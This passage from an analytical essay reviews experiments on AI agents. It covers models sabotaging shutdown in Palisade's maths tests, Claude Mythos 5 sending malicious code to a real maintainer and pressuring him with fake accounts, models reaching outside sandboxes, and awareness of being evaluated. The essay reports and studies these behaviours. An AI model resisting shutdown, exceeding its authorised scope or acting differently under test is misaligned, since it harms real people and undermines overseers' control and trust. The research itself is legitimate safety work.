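The hint's effect fits the requirement that a planner's model contain both a benefit and a way to obtain it. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the same access to the computer with or without the hint, but they could learn from the hint that they had something to gain by using that access. A model that estimates its chance of winning at 30% by ordinary play and 20% by interfering should play chess. If it then learns that ordinary play wins only 1% of the time, it should interfere, unless it objects to cheating. But the models may also have taken the hint as a suggestion that the researchers wanted them to try something else.

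Stockfish had the same goal in the same games and only played chess, as we would expect of an engine that models nothing but the board. But the games are a poor test of that explanation, because the players differed in other ways. Stockfish can output only chess moves, so it couldn't have issued a command even if it had represented the computer. It was built to search and evaluate positions, whereas reasoning models are trained on human text and then rewarded for completing tasks. It also had no written instruction to interpret loosely. Finally, it was much stronger than its opponent, and a player with a 99% chance of winning has almost nothing to gain from interfering, however much it knows about the computer.

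### Shutdown during a maths test

Palisade's other experiment resembles the antenna agent's ten-step job. In more than 100,000 trials, Palisade gave thirteen models a series of maths problems and told them partway through that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown. Some models sabotaged the shutdown mechanism and carried on. OpenAI's o3 sometimes did this even when it had been instructed to allow the shutdown.

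According to a summary by BlueDot, which runs AI safety courses, researchers at Google DeepMind replied that ambiguous instructions explained this better than self-preservation. The model had instructions to solve all the problems and also to allow a shutdown that would prevent it from doing so. The researchers built their own version of the test for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and ran it 1,000 times with each set of instructions. They counted the model as compliant only if it asked for the next problem straight away.

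| What the instructions contained | Compliance |
|---|---|
| Nothing about shutdown | 7% |
| A warning that a shutdown might come, and that the model must allow it | 84% |
| A statement that allowing shutdown takes priority over everything else | 100% |
| The same statement, and news that a newer model will replace this one | 100% |

The 7% figure makes Gemini seem more resistant to shutdown than it was. Gemini often tried to submit its answers early or save its work, and the strict measure counts both as failures. Palisade had counted only successful sabotage. With the last two sets of instructions, o3 and o4-mini also made no attempt to avoid shutdown in 500 runs each.

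In another variation, the shutdown came only after the model had submitted its answers, and all three models complied every time. This works like Ward and colleagues' behavioural test, with the submitted answers as the guaranteed outcome. The result suggests that the models had resisted shutdown so they could finish the task.

One of the Palisade researchers has since agreed that the behaviour comes largely from something like a drive to complete tasks rather than a general wish to survive. This is consistent with Omohundro's argument, which concerns instrumental incentives of this kind.

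Clearer instructions didn't remove the incentive either, because a model that allows the shutdown still fails to hand in its answers. The instructions made obedience count for more than the answers, just as a strong enough dislike of taking a server without permission stops the antenna agent from doing so. An instruction about shutdown might not stop a model from breaking some other rule to finish its work. The Google DeepMind researchers didn't claim that their wording would work everywhere, and Palisade's clarified instructions reduced resistance without eliminating it.

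A model might also prevent a shutdown even if it has no task to finish. Fortune (2026) describes University of California research in which AI models acted to preserve other models, and did so more often when they knew other models existed. The researchers suggested that the models might be imitating the way people protect one another, or might have a general aversion to harming other agents. Neither would be an instrumental incentive, but a model would still need some representation of the other model to protect it.

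### When the target is real

In 89% of the runs in which Gemini received the advance warning and still failed to comply, its written reasoning raised the possibility that the shutdown message was part of a puzzle. Perhaps agents break rules in tests because they think nothing real is at stake.

An accident allowed UK AISI to investigate this. In July 2026, it was testing Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on challenges that involve retrieving protected data from a simulated network. UK AISI's *Incident Report* describes the conditions as deliberately permissive, with open internet access and some safety filters disabled. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 went beyond the test's intended scope in ways that affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs.

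UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) describes the worst case, in which Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and used fake accounts to press its maintainer to accept it. The attempt caused no real-world harm. Mythos 5 had called the people it was targeting "personas", as if they were characters in the exercise. In a passage of its technical report quoted by the blogger Simon Willison, AISI says it is uncertain how far the model recognised that it was acting against real people. If the model didn't know its targets were real, it resembles Louis, who didn't know that the man he ran over was his uncle.

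*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested whether that mistake explained the attack. During long tasks, the software replaces an agent's record of its work with a summary, from which the agent continues. The researchers took a summary from just before the attack and replaced misleading words such as "persona" with neutral ones. They then added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real outsider and that the internet connection was real. The model continued from the edited summary for up to 50 turns, while another program simulated the results of its commands so that the model couldn't reach anyone. The researchers ran 25 trials at each of nine levels of evidence, from no additions to all 16.

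The extra evidence did not change how often Mythos 5 continued the attack. It did so in every trial, even with all 16 additions. The researchers counted preparations for an attack as well as attempts. Yet when they asked it directly, about four additions were enough for it to say, more often than not, that attacking was out of scope and would harm a real person. When the summary also contained a section telling it not to attack, it continued in only 3 of 25 trials.

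Mythos 5 was the most extreme case, but most of the other models in the main comparison also continued attacks that they said would harm real people. Claude Opus 5.5 was the exception and never attacked. The gap between what the models said and what they did depended partly on what the researchers asked. When they asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap was clear in Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.

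Järviniemi and colleagues think Mythos 5 engaged in a kind of motivated reasoning. They listed 15 bad arguments that models gave when asked whether the maintainer was real. One of the most common was that the project contained a file for an AI coding assistant, although plenty of real programmers use such assistants. Every bad argument they found favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which would have made it acceptable to continue. They suspect that training rewarded models for finishing tasks and so encouraged reasoning that let them carry on, but they had no access to the training details.

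These results make it harder to say what a language model's model of the world contains. The antenna agent has one set of predictions and uses all of them when it plans. Mythos 5, by contrast, could answer correctly that the maintainer was real and then act as if he weren't, or as if that didn't matter. Maia-2 similarly represented chess threats while predicting moves that ignored them. A system's answers about a fact are therefore an unreliable guide to whether that fact affects its plans.

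### How common the attacks are

The same researchers also ran eight models through 100 simulated cybersecurity challenges to measure how often the models would try to deliver malicious code to someone outside the test. They read the models' written reasoning to find the usual reasons for stopping.

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for stopping |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical barriers |
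| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical barriers |

GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 have the same score for different reasons. GPT-5.5 mostly stopped because it saw no workable way to succeed, like an antenna agent that knows about the stop but not how to prevent it. It might attack if it had better tools. Opus 5.5 mostly stopped because it judged that the attack was out of scope or would do harm, and better tools wouldn't change that. Opus 4.8's score is probably too low, because it ran out of room for its reasoning in 153 of 200 runs.

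GPT-6 Astra's figure is difficult to interpret because in 89% of its runs it stated in its reasoning that the results of its commands were fabricated. It was right, so it might have behaved differently on a real network. But a model's belief that it is in a simulation is not a reliable safeguard. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real outside systems. Their instructions stated that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the open internet.

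### Reaching outside a sandbox

Agents also leave their sandboxes during more routine work. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, November 2026) reports tests of Claude models in a deliberately weakened sandbox. Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Opus 5.5 and 3.1% for the new Mythos 5.2.

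A model that rarely misbehaves outside its sandbox may still reach outside it. *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) describes an Anthropic test that gives a model a routine task in a weakened sandbox and places something outside that would help it finish. Recent Claude models reached outside in a fifth to a third of cases, though they behaved badly there much less often than earlier models. Simple measures, such as describing the sandbox and its rules to the model, cut the rate of reaching outside by up to 96%, enough to lower a 25% rate to 1%.

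Siren gives the model both a benefit from leaving its sandbox and a means of doing so, so its rates don't measure how often agents leave sandboxes in ordinary use. Getting a useful file is also not the same as accumulating power. An outside tester saw Mythos 5.1 exploit a sandbox flaw to read files outside its environment, which Anthropic rated as low severity. In its monitoring, the company found no overtly malicious actions or long-term strategic deception.

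The fall from 39% to 3.1% might reflect better alignment or better recognition of tests. Mythos 5 mentioned the possibility of an alignment test in only 2% of AISI's simulated challenges, while later Anthropic models mentioned it much more often. cheema (2026) points out a similar problem with Anthropic's audits of Mythos 5.2 in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*. In 43% of the transcripts, an AI judge linked the model's internal awareness of being tested to a choice it made, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1. Anthropic said little about whether this awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. If it mostly improves behaviour in tests, Mythos 5.2 might use outside credentials or files more often in real work than the 3.1% suggests.

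### The missing comparison

All of these agents knew what a computer was. The researchers changed what they told the agents about a particular shutdown, target or sandbox, but never removed the general knowledge that made such facts useful. They also never gave the same opportunities to an agent whose model leaves out the computer.

An experiment could take a chess network like Karvonen's, which learned from game transcripts alone, and connect a few extra outputs to commands that alter the game. The opponent would be strong enough that the network usually lost, so altering the game would help it. If the network chose its actions by predicting future board positions, and its predictions contained nothing about the extra outputs, it should have no reason to prefer them. Comparing the network with a language model of equal playing strength, given the same commands and opponent, would show how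 much difference a wider model of the world makes.

The researchers would have to stop training the network before the test. If they kept rewarding it for real wins, it could find a useful command by trial and error without representing the computer, much as Layzell's circuits came to use radio signals. After the test, they could restart training as a second experiment and count how many games it took for the network to develop the habit of using such a command.

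Filtering the training data would allow a closer comparison. Researchers could train two language models in the same way, except that one never saw text about operating systems or servers. But the filtered model might leave the game alone simply because it doesn't understand commands and can't use them. The researchers could give both models a list of commands with a plain description of what each one does to the game. The filtered model would then know how to interfere, so the experiment would instead test how little an agent has to be told before it starts to do so.
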